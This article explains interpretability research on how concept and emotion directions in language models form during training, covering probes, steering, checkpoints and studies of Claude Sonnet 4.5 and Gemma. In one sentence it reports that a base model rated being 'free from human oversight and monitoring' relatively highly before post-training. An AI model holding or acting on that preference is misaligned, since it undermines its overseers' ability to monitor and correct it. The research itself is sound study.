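# How Directions for Emotions and Other Concepts Form During Language-Model Training

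## What a concept direction is and where in training it could come from

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To do this, the network produces long lists of numbers. These lists shift in a consistent way when the text involves a particular concept, such as anger, calm, truth or cruelty, and researchers call such a shift a *concept direction*. Before training, the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, also known as parameters) are random, so a finished model must have acquired its concept directions during training. Researchers study when this happens and what causes it.

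### From text to activations

The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one in the embedding table. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current list for a token, computes something from it, and adds the result to the list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running list its usual name, the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

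A layer has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in one notation. Attention copies information over from earlier tokens; a feed-forward network then processes each token by itself. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell .$$

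After the last layer the model converts the stream into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities.

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point with 4,096 coordinates, so all possible activations together make up a space, called *activation space*. We have no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream and the weights that interact with it would not change what the model does. Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions in the space rather than in individual numbers.

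### Finding a direction

Imagine a model whose activations have only three numbers, and four sentences:

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| She slammed the door and swore at him. | (2, 5, 1) |
| He tore up the bill in a fury. | (4, 7, 3) |
| She closed the door and sat down. | (2, 1, 4) |
| He paid the bill and went home. | (4, 3, 6) |

The two angry sentences average (3, 6, 2), and the two calm ones average (3, 2, 5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, 4, −3), the direction for anger in this tiny model. This method is called *difference of means*.

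The sentences about bills also differ from those about doors, by (2, 2, 2), but each topic appears once in each group, so this difference cancels out. If both angry sentences had been about bills and both calm ones about doors, the subtraction would have given (2, 6, −1), a mix of anger and bills. Researchers spend much of their effort avoiding this mixing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built 171 emotion vectors for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by this kind of subtraction, using whole stories instead of sentences.

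Multiplying a sentence's activation by the direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives the sentence a score for the concept. The angry sentences score 17 and 19, and the calm ones score −8 and −6. A fifth sentence with activation (5, 6, 2) scores 18, so it counts as angry. A *probe* is a simple classifier that computes the same kind of score with weights learned from labelled activations. A concept is *decodable* if a probe can read it from activations in this way.

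In the toy model, the direction accounts for everything that separates an angry sentence from its calm twin, but in real models it accounts for only part of such a difference. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had a language model write up 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average good-minus-bad difference for held-out events pointed almost exactly along the direction extracted from the other events. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.953 and 0.975. But removing that direction from the difference between a single pair of texts typically left 83 to 91% of the difference's length, and part of the remainder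 varied systematically with tone and audience. A direction of this sort is a good description of what many instances of a concept share, but a much less complete description of any single instance.

### Steering

Reading a direction shows that information is present. It does not show that the model does anything with it: a probe might pick up a by-product that no later layer ever consults. *Steering* tests this by changing the activation while the model runs and watching the output. The weights stay as they are. In the form given in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the operation is

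$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d ,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ a coefficient that sets the strength. In the toy model, adding (0, 4, −3) once to the calm door sentence, (2, 1, 4), gives (2, 5, 1), which is exactly the activation of the angry one. If the model's continuation turns angry too, later layers respond to the direction, and the concept is *steerable*.

Intervening on a representation gives better evidence than a probe that the model uses it, though it is easy to read too much into the result. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves. A probe could read the state in every version they trained, so they did not count readability as evidence of use. When they edited the state inside the model, it applied the next move to the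 edited value in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

They then tested ordinary steering vectors on two language tasks, with less tidy results. The vectors that worked were 26 times (Llama) and 77 times (Qwen) as long as the natural change in the activation when the model takes up the task, and at natural size they had little effect. Both settings were hand-picked and the vectors were averaged from attention outputs, so the ratios may not hold for emotion directions. But I think the same caution applies to any emotion direction, because an activation that the model would never produce itself can still push it into writing angry prose.

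### The stages of training

Training begins from random weights. In *pretraining*, by far the longest stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, and at each token the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. No one labels the text as angry or calm. This stage produces the *base model*, which continues text and has no fixed character as an assistant.

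*Post-training* turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict tokens, but from example conversations in which an assistant answers well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward determines which kinds become more likely. The reward can be as simple as an automatic check that a sum is right.

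*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much training went into each stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The main pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages then completed the base model: "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension to longer documents on another 50 or 100 billion. For the model with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

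### Checkpoints, and who publishes them

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. Developers save them routinely so they can resume training after a crash. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can run the same sentences through every one, extract the direction each time, and see when it appears and whether it then changes.

This depends on developers releasing the intermediate copies, and few do. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), from the research group EleutherAI, set the example for later releases. The group trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order and released 154 checkpoints of each: one with the initial random weights, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps to the end. The closely spaced early checkpoints are useful if a direction forms fast. The random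 checkpoint is a baseline, since anything a probe finds there cannot have come from training.

The LLM360 project followed with Amber, an English model, and CrystalCoder (or Crystal), trained on English and code. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes both. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a Swiss model family covering more than 1,800 languages.

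| Family | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Public checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model | Biderman and colleagues |
| Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 360 | Liu and colleagues |
| CrystalCoder | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 143 | Liu and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | all saved copies, every stage | Ettinger and colleagues |
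| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | final and intermediate | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announced thousands of intermediate checkpoints for the previous OLMo generation, and the developers also released checkpoints from the end of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Researchers can therefore study post-training one stage at a time too, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses such sequences for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the related Tülu 3.

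The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish checkpoints from their training. Liu and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers tended to disclose less about newer and more capable models, even when they released the final weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one of the most detailed published accounts of emotion directions, but nobody outside Anthropic can trace how those directions formed. Outsiders know when directions form only from studies of smaller models, including the Pythia models, which were trained on a fiftieth as much text as Apertus.

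### Three rival answers

Where, then, would a direction for anger come from?

It might come straight out of word statistics. *Furious* and *livid* occur in similar company, and a model can learn that much with hardly any machinery. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers at all, only an embedding table and an output table. The best such a model can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token. On this answer a direction for anger is a summary of which words go together, available almost as soon as training starts. (Not quite from the start, since at random weights there is nothing to summarise.)

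Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, offers partial support from the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell computed 171 emotion vectors from the embedding table alone, without running any layers, and compared their main axis with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, its *valence*. The correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31 of 46. For *arousal*, how activated or intense an emotion is, the embeddings gave a correlation of only 0.18 on the second axis. Layer 31 gave 0.67, but that result held up only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers. The embedding table therefore already captures a good part of valence but little of arousal. Layer order doesn't show when in training these directions formed, because the embedding table came from a finished model and had also been through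 all of pretraining.

Sofroniew and colleagues argue for a second answer, that pretraining builds emotion representations because they help the model predict what people write and do. Humans wrote most of the pretraining text, and much of it is about them. A frustrated customer words a complaint differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that works out the emotional state will predict the next words better. This usefulness is a reason to expect such directions to form, but it doesn't tell us how much text a model must train on before they improve its predictions.

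Older evidence suggests that training on prediction alone can be enough to form a concept direction. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017) trained a network only to predict the next byte of Amazon reviews. They found a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose value tracked how favourable a review was. Setting that value by hand changed the sentiment of the text the network wrote. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023) found that GPT-2 and Pythia models represent sentiment mostly along one direction of the residual stream, and that intervening on this direction changes the output.

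The third answer is that the directions come from post-training. Developers train an assistant to be warm, patient and even-tempered, and perhaps this training produces the directions for calm or affection. The review network and the GPT-2 and Pythia models count against this answer because they had no assistant training, and so does Hollowell's finding of the broad layout of emotions in a base model. Post-training could still connect existing directions to the behavior of the assistant, which Sofroniew and colleagues describe as a character the model writes, much as a novelist would. They hold that the model fills out this character from what it learned about humans in pretraining, and that the machinery inherited from pretraining may be adapted to new uses.

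Checkpoints can help separate these answers because each implies a different time for the direction to appear. If word statistics suffice, the direction should appear very early and need little context. If it forms because it helps predict behaviour, it should appear later and respond to situations described without emotion words, such as an eviction notice or a dog that died this morning. If post-training installs it, the base model should fail the test and the SFT checkpoint should pass. Each answer could also be right for some emotions and not others, or for valence but not arousal. The last two answers are harder to separate than the stage names suggest, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining. A direction that first appeared there would date from pretraining, but training on assistant-style data might have caused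 it.

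## How researchers decide when a direction has formed

To date a direction, researchers choose a test and run it on every checkpoint they have. The *onset* is the earliest checkpoint that passes. There are four common tests: a newly trained probe can read the concept, the direction resembles the one in the finished model, steering with the direction works, or the model's own predictions depend on it. These can give quite different dates for one concept in one model. (Researchers who search for features without naming a concept first can use the decoder norm instead, a measure of how strongly a feature contributes to a checkpoint's activations.)

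### A new probe can read the concept

For this test, researchers train a fresh probe at each checkpoint and count how many held-out sentences it classifies correctly. Suppose that the activations of angry and calm sentences scatter around two means, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the means are a distance $\delta$ apart. The best boundary lies halfway between the means, and the accuracy is

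$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(\delta/2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. At an early checkpoint A the means are 0.2 apart, so the accuracy is $\Phi(0.1)$, about 54%. At a later checkpoint B they are 2 apart and the accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, about 84%.

Researchers can correctly say that the direction formed at A or at B, depending on the threshold they use, so a date means little unless the threshold is given with it. With 10,000 test sentences, 54% is eight standard errors above chance, so a researcher who requires only "better than chance" will choose A, while one who requires 80% will choose B.

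A probe can pass too early by learning which words go with which label. If most of the angry sentences contain *furious* or *livid*, it only has to recognise those words. Researchers can check for this with a *control task*, in which they give every word a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its score from the first probe's to get the first probe's *selectivity*. They can also compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Tsatsos (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* for probes that separate harmful from harmless requests in four base models. The scores were AUCs, which give the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. When both harmful and harmless prompts contained alarming words, the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93 and the text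 classifier 0.73. On prompts from other authors, the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so the weakest probe barely beat the text classifier.

Training a probe on too little labelled data can make a direction seem to form later than it did. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, cut the training data of a part-of-speech probe to one sixty-fourth, and its median accuracy across the same checkpoints fell from 82% to 72%. If the threshold were 80%, the probe trained on less data would reach it later in the model's training, or not at all. Probing the wrong layer has the same effect.

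### The direction resembles its final form

Researchers can also compare a direction across checkpoints, either by cosine similarity or by reusing one checkpoint's probe on the others without retraining it. At another checkpoint in the example, C, the means are still 2 apart, but the direction from one to the other has turned by 60 degrees.

| Checkpoint | Distance between means | Direction | New probe | Probe from B |
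|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | same as B | 54% | 54% |
| B | 2 | reference | 84% | 84% |
| C | 2 | turned 60° | 84% | 69% |

B's probe scores an activation by its position along the old direction. Along that direction, the means at C are only $2 \times \cos 60° = 1$ apart, while the noise is as large as before, so the accuracy is $\Phi(0.5)$, about 69%. If the direction had rotated by 90 degrees, B's probe would do no better than chance. The new probe shows that the model lost nothing and the direction only rotated, but a researcher with only B's probe would report that the model had partly lost the concept.

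The same mistake can make a concept seem to form later than it did. If C is the finished model and researchers apply its probe to earlier checkpoints, the probe scores 69% at B. With a threshold of 80%, they would conclude that the concept formed at C, although a new probe could already detect it at B.

Tsatsos derived the general rule: under round noise like this, when a direction turns by $\theta$, a reused probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes. Tsatsos then moved probes from the four base models to versions that the company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from a stronger reasoning model. The harmfulness direction had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, so the rule predicted that the probes would keep 82 to 86% of the separation. They kept 88 to 98%, and their AUC changed by at most 0.011, probably because part of the turn was perpendicular to the probe's weights,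 where it can't affect the score. This is an exploratory result from four model families, and Tsatsos found that probes did not consistently keep more separation than predicted in instruction-tuned models. Still, it means that an angle alone is a poor guide to how much separation a probe has lost. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median, turned by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

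A reused probe can lose accuracy even if the direction hasn't rotated. If training moves both classes by 1 along the direction, B's boundary runs through the mean of one class, and accuracy drops from 84% to about 74%. AUC stays the same, because it depends only on which sentences score higher.

Cosine similarity has a different problem, which is that sampling noise can make a fixed direction appear to rotate. Suppose an activation has 1,000 numbers, a researcher averages 1,000 sentences per class, and the true direction is identical at A and B. The estimated difference of means then contains noise with a length of about 1.4. At B, that is shorter than the true difference of 2, but at A it is seven times the true difference of 0.2. The two estimates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.11, an apparent rotation of 83 degrees.

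Researchers can address this by estimating the direction twice at each checkpoint, from separate sets of sentences. In this example, the two estimates would have a cosine similarity of 0.67 at B but only 0.02 at A, so the data at A cannot show whether the direction rotated. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) applies such a split-half check to 17 concepts in 29 models. It tracks directions across layers rather than through training, but comparisons between checkpoints need the check just as much.

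Cosines can also be too high, which makes a direction from early in training look fully formed. A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values, and they can dominate the cosine. In one of the model families Tsatsos studied, the uncorrected cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts went into the estimate. After Tsatsos rescaled the coordinates, it was stable at about 0.82.

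### Steering with it works

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the steering test to checkpoints of CrystalCoder by adding an anger direction and having ChatGPT rate the anger in the output. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the effect rose sharply. The model could write angry text on request before steering worked. The paper describes the early directions as mostly noise and treats its indicators of onset as heuristic cues.

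Two of their choices affect when a direction appears to form. They gave every checkpoint a little dialogue training before testing it, so the result reflects both the checkpoint and that training. (Some extraction methods work only once a model writes fluent text, which alone can delay an onset.) They also used one steering strength throughout. If the typical size of an activation changes during training, the same strength steers some checkpoints harder than others. Steering too hard, as Shih and colleagues needed to, can make a checkpoint pass the test too early.

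*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers an explanation for why steering can fail when a probe already succeeds. Adding a direction to an activation changes the model's word scores by roughly the product of that direction and the output table. If this product favours words like *furious* and *rage*, the output becomes angrier. If it favours unrelated words, steering has no useful effect, however well the direction separates the two classes.

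Billa measured this alignment by applying the output table directly to activations in the middle of the network and counting how often the right answer came out on top. There were three cases:

- If even a small nonlinear network could not recover the answer, the concept was not there yet and no steering method could work.
- If the nonlinear network succeeded but the output table failed, the concept was present in a form that ordinary steering could not use. For capitals and their countries in Gemma 2 2B, the network recovered every answer and the output table only 28% at its best layer.
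- If the output table succeeded as well, steering with a difference of means worked.

Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, this alignment predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Alignment was high for continents, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For odd and even numbers, alignment was close to zero and the typical gain was below 0.01. All of Billa's concepts had one-word answers, but a whole paragraph can express anger without using any particular word, so a direction for anger might steer well and still score poorly on this measure.

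Steering results also depend on the layer and the model's size. Billa could steer Gemma's answers from London to Paris at a late layer but not at the middle layer, where researchers usually try first. In Pythia models, Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion, so some concepts would have no onset in a small model.

A steering test can also fail because of the sentences used to compute the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links success to data in which the individual differences between paired examples point the same way and the two classes are well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that separation predicts success, and cites earlier work in which the dataset often explained steerability better than the model did. When steering fails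 at a checkpoint, researchers should try other sentences before concluding that the model lacks a usable direction.

### The model's own predictions depend on it

The most demanding test is whether the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it. Researchers remove or replace part of an activation and see whether the model's predictions get worse, or they check whether its answers change with the concept.

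Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models could judge if statements, including negated ones, were true. Using probes, the study could recover the truth almost perfectly from six base models and their post-trained versions, but several base models' answers did not reflect it until post-training corrected them. Researchers would therefore conclude that a direction for truth formed during pretraining if they used probes, but during post-training if they relied on the models' answers.

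Tests of whether a model uses a direction can also be wrong. The model's answers can lag behind the direction's formation because the model has not yet learned to handle the question. Removing the direction may do no damage because other parts of the network carry the same information, which makes the estimated onset too late. The edit may also produce an unnatural activation that disrupts the model, and researchers can mistake this damage for dependence on the concept.

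### How much of an activation the predictions need

*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) compared reading and use at eight checkpoints of each of seven models. Three small Pythia models and OLMo-1B predict the next token, while two EuroBERT models and the French ModernCamemBERT fill in hidden words.

Bernas and colleagues studied components of each model's activations rather than looking for named concepts. They took the output of the feed-forward network at six layers per model and split it with four standard mathematical methods, allowing between 257 and 1,025 components depending on the model. They then fitted a *mask*, which gives each component a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of it to keep. The fitting balanced preserving a chosen target against keeping as little as possible. Next, they rebuilt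 the activation from what the mask kept, put it back into the model, and measured the effect on new text. They repeated this for four targets.

| What the mask had to preserve | Components kept | Change in predictions | Accuracy lost (points) | Error in the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| What a simple translator into the output layer can read | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
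| The predictions of the rest of the model | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| The final checkpoint's activation, after a learned conversion | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

The numbers are medians across the seven models. The change in predictions is relative to the model's original loss. An activation error of 0 means a perfect copy, and an error of 1 is as bad as replacing every activation with the average activation.

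The masks that preserved predictions thus kept about a fifteenth of the components and got the activation almost entirely wrong, yet the predictions hardly moved. Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation that holds for small errors:

$$\text{change in predictions} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\lambda R ,$$

where $R$ is the squared error in the activation and $\bar\lambda$ is how sensitive the rest of the model is in the directions where the error lies. A mask that has to reconstruct the activation keeps $R$ small and takes no account of $\bar\lambda$. Imagine an activation with two components. One has a variance of 9 and the later layers ignore it; the other has a variance of 1 and they rely on it. If the mask can keep only one, reconstruction favours the large component, for an error of 10% and ruined predictions. A mask chosen for predictions keeps the small one, and has an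 error of 90% and no effect on the output. The large component might be perfectly readable by a probe all the same.

These models may use more than 6.6% of what they represent. The share ranged from 0.6% in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in the smallest Pythia model. It also depends on the penalty for keeping components, which was the same for all targets although their losses are on different scales. In 93% of matched comparisons between the reconstruction and prediction masks, the smaller mask did more harm to the predictions, so making the prediction masks small reduced their accuracy somewhat.

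Another reason for caution is that the edit changes only one layer's feed-forward output and leaves everything else in the residual stream unchanged. In ModernCamemBERT, 31% of the prediction masks reduced every component to below half strength, which suggests that the model could often do almost entirely without that layer's contribution for the one token tested.

The models showed no common pattern of maturing across checkpoints. In the Pythia models and OLMo-1B, the masks disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 1.00 between checkpoint and disturbance for the first three targets. In the smaller EuroBERT, the masks disturbed predictions less at later checkpoints, with correlations of −0.62 to −0.79. The prediction masks of the Pythia models also grew by 25 to 32 percentage points between the first and last checkpoint, so later training may have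 made these models rely on more of each layer's output. In the other four models, the prediction masks changed by 3 points at most.

The conversion to the final checkpoint is relevant to whether early directions resemble late ones. With two of the methods for splitting activations, components from the final checkpoint did better than components from the earliest one in all seven models. With the other two methods, they did worse in most models, even though the final checkpoint was only being compared with itself. So the apparent resemblance between early and late components depends partly on how researchers split the activations.

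Bernas and colleagues say that their profiles are not onset times. They set no threshold for preservation and did not follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. They had one training run per model and tested one token per text. Their checkpoints also start late, at step 1,000 for the two smallest Pythia models and step 10,000 for the next size up.

### Does a better probe mean that the model has just learned the concept?

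Wang and colleagues show that much happens before step 1,000 in two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They studied twelve linguistic concepts at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to the end of training at step 143,000. The concepts included parts of speech, grammatical relations, types of named entity and word frequencies, but no emotions.

They start by objecting that earlier checkpoint studies treated a rise in probe accuracy as the moment when the model acquired a concept. They argue that nobody has independently validated this assumption. The two-class example shows how it could fail even with a fresh probe. If the means stay 2 apart but the noise around them halves, accuracy rises from 84% to 98%, even though the model may only have reduced unrelated variation.

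Wang and colleagues therefore looked at the training loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. For each token they computed the loss gradient $g$, which gives the change in the loss for a small shift of the activation in any direction. They then asked what share of the squared gradient falls within the concept's directions $U$, which they took from a probe trained at that checkpoint:

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2} .$$

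With $d$ numbers per activation, $k$ random directions would catch $k/d$ of the squared gradient on average. The score is $\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$. The *Concept Energy* is this score minus the same score for a control probe trained on random labels. In the 410-million-parameter model, an activation has 1,024 numbers. If a concept's single direction catches 8/1,024 of the squared gradient, it scores 3. If the control direction catches 2/1,024, it scores 1, and the Concept Energy is 2.

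Concept Energy was close to zero during the first 32 steps. From step 64 it was positive in about nine out of ten measurements, and it peaked by step 1,000 for most of the grammatical and semantic concepts. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger. So for these concepts, the loss was sensitive to the relevant directions before the probes improved fastest.

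However, the order depends heavily on how the event is defined. When it was defined as the highest peak instead of the first, Concept Energy led for 8 concepts in one model and 7 in the other. When it was defined as the point where half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, Concept Energy led for only 4 in each model. The choice matters because 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. For example, Concept Energy for word frequency peaked early in some layers and was high again late in training, long after probes could read word frequency well.

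It is also unclear how much a peak reveals about learning. A large gradient along a direction means a small shift along it would change the loss. That could be because training is still building the concept, or because the model already relies on it. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

They also compared these internal dates with behaviour. The best example is subject–verb agreement, as in *the keys to the cabinet are*, in the 410-million-parameter model. Probe selectivity rose fastest around step 297, and Concept Energy peaked around step 357. These dates are too close to put in order because each checkpoint comes at about twice the step of the one before. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,414. All three dates fall within the first 1% of training, but the behavioural one came after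 roughly four times as many steps as the internal two. Some of the probe's early improvement may have come from the last word before the verb rather than from grammar, since a guess based only on that word is right 85% of the time and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps.

Word frequency follows the opposite order, staying readable after its influence on the output has faded. The models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger, then moved away as the models learned to use context. Probes could still read word frequency from the activations at the end of training.

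## Emotion directions in finished models compared

Most detailed work on emotion directions uses finished models because few developers release earlier checkpoints. Researchers can still learn something about when a direction formed by comparing a finished model with its base model, which gives them just two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from the end of post-training. If the base model passes a test for an emotion direction, the direction formed during pretraining.

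### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the text for their experiments. It wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The topics were the same for every emotion, so they cancel out, as the doors and bills did in the toy model. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

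The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average over all 171 emotions.

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which these varied most, known as *principal components*. They took enough components to cover half of the variation and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them. The main results also held without this step. Most of these results come from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

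Principal components also show how the emotion vectors are arranged. The first component is the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining difference. In Claude, the first runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older psychological study, position on the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence ratings, and position on the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal ratings.

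Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this layout surprising, and they expect much simpler models of word meaning to show something similar. Their better evidence that the vectors respond to more than vocabulary comes from a prompt in which a user feels great after taking some Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams changes only one digit, but it raises the reading for *terrified* in the later layers.

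They also tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities, such as helping with poetry or with fraud, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The more strongly an activity activated the *blissful* vector, the higher its rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). For *hostile*, the correlation was −0.74.

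Next, they steered with one vector at a time while the model read half of the activities. The *blissful* vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the *hostile* vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted preferences before steering. They added each vector across several layers at half the length of a typical activation, so the earlier caution about unnaturally large edits applies.

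### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the same prompts to the base model and the finished one to see what post-training had changed. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were challenging, such as one in which a lonely user asks the model to take their side against their family. In both models, they measured the cosine similarity between each of the 171 emotion vectors and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

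The two profiles had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The changes themselves were much the same for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90, though somewhat larger on the challenging ones. These are some of the average readings:

| Emotion | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
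| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a shift towards lower valence and lower arousal. The fall in arousal looks more consistent than the fall in valence, since the pleasant emotions *serene*, *thankful* and *peaceful* also rose, and *spiteful*, a very unpleasant one, fell the most.

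The comparison's most important limitation is that it used one set of vectors, extracted from the post-trained model, for both models. It did not measure whether the directions themselves had moved, so the rise in *brooding* has two possible explanations. The post-trained model's activations may point further along a direction that both models share, or the base model may represent brooding along a slightly different direction, which the post-trained model's vector partly misses.

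They assume that the first explanation accounts for most of the change, and one of their experiments supports this. When they repeated the preference test on the base model with the same vectors, steering worked there too, with a correlation of 0.87 across vectors. Steering should have failed if the base model's directions had been very different. A moderate rotation would be harder to rule out, because a vector that is off by 30 degrees still has 87% of its length along the original direction.

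In the preference test, the rating for "be free from human oversight and monitoring" fell from 1,619 in the base model to 620 in the post-trained model. But its *hostile* reading only went from 0.012 to 0.011, and its *blissful* reading fell by about 0.006. Post-training probably lowered this preference mostly through changes other than those in the emotion vectors.

In Anthropic's summary, Sofroniew and colleagues write that emotion vectors are "inherited from pretraining" and that post-training shapes how they activate. In the paper, they write more cautiously that the vectors are "likely to be largely inherited". Their experiments show that the base model has emotion directions that researchers can read and steer with, but not that stories, forums and other human writing were enough to produce them.

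The base model had evidently already learned about AI assistants. When asked how it felt about being retired, it generated a description of itself as an AI assistant "created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". The question had mentioned Anthropic, but not this slogan, so some of the model's training text must have described assistants or come from them. A base model may well have trained on assistant text, as Olmo 3's did in midtraining.

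### The same method on a base model from Google

Hollowell repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, changing as little else as possible. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new ones to the same design. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

The vectors were arranged very similarly to Claude's. The first component covered 26.7% of the variation, compared with about 27% in Claude, and the correlations with valence (0.72) and arousal (0.67) are also close to Claude's. But Hollowell does not count the arousal axis as replicated, because it appeared only in a late layer and with the full set of emotions.

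That conclusion depends on treating arousal as the second component. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up study of six models, recomputed the components from only the 45 emotions with human ratings. Arousal then moved to the third component in every model, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.77. The second and third components accounted for nearly equal amounts of variation, so a small change in the list of emotions could swap them. The models still represented arousal, but a researcher who checked only the second component would have missed it.

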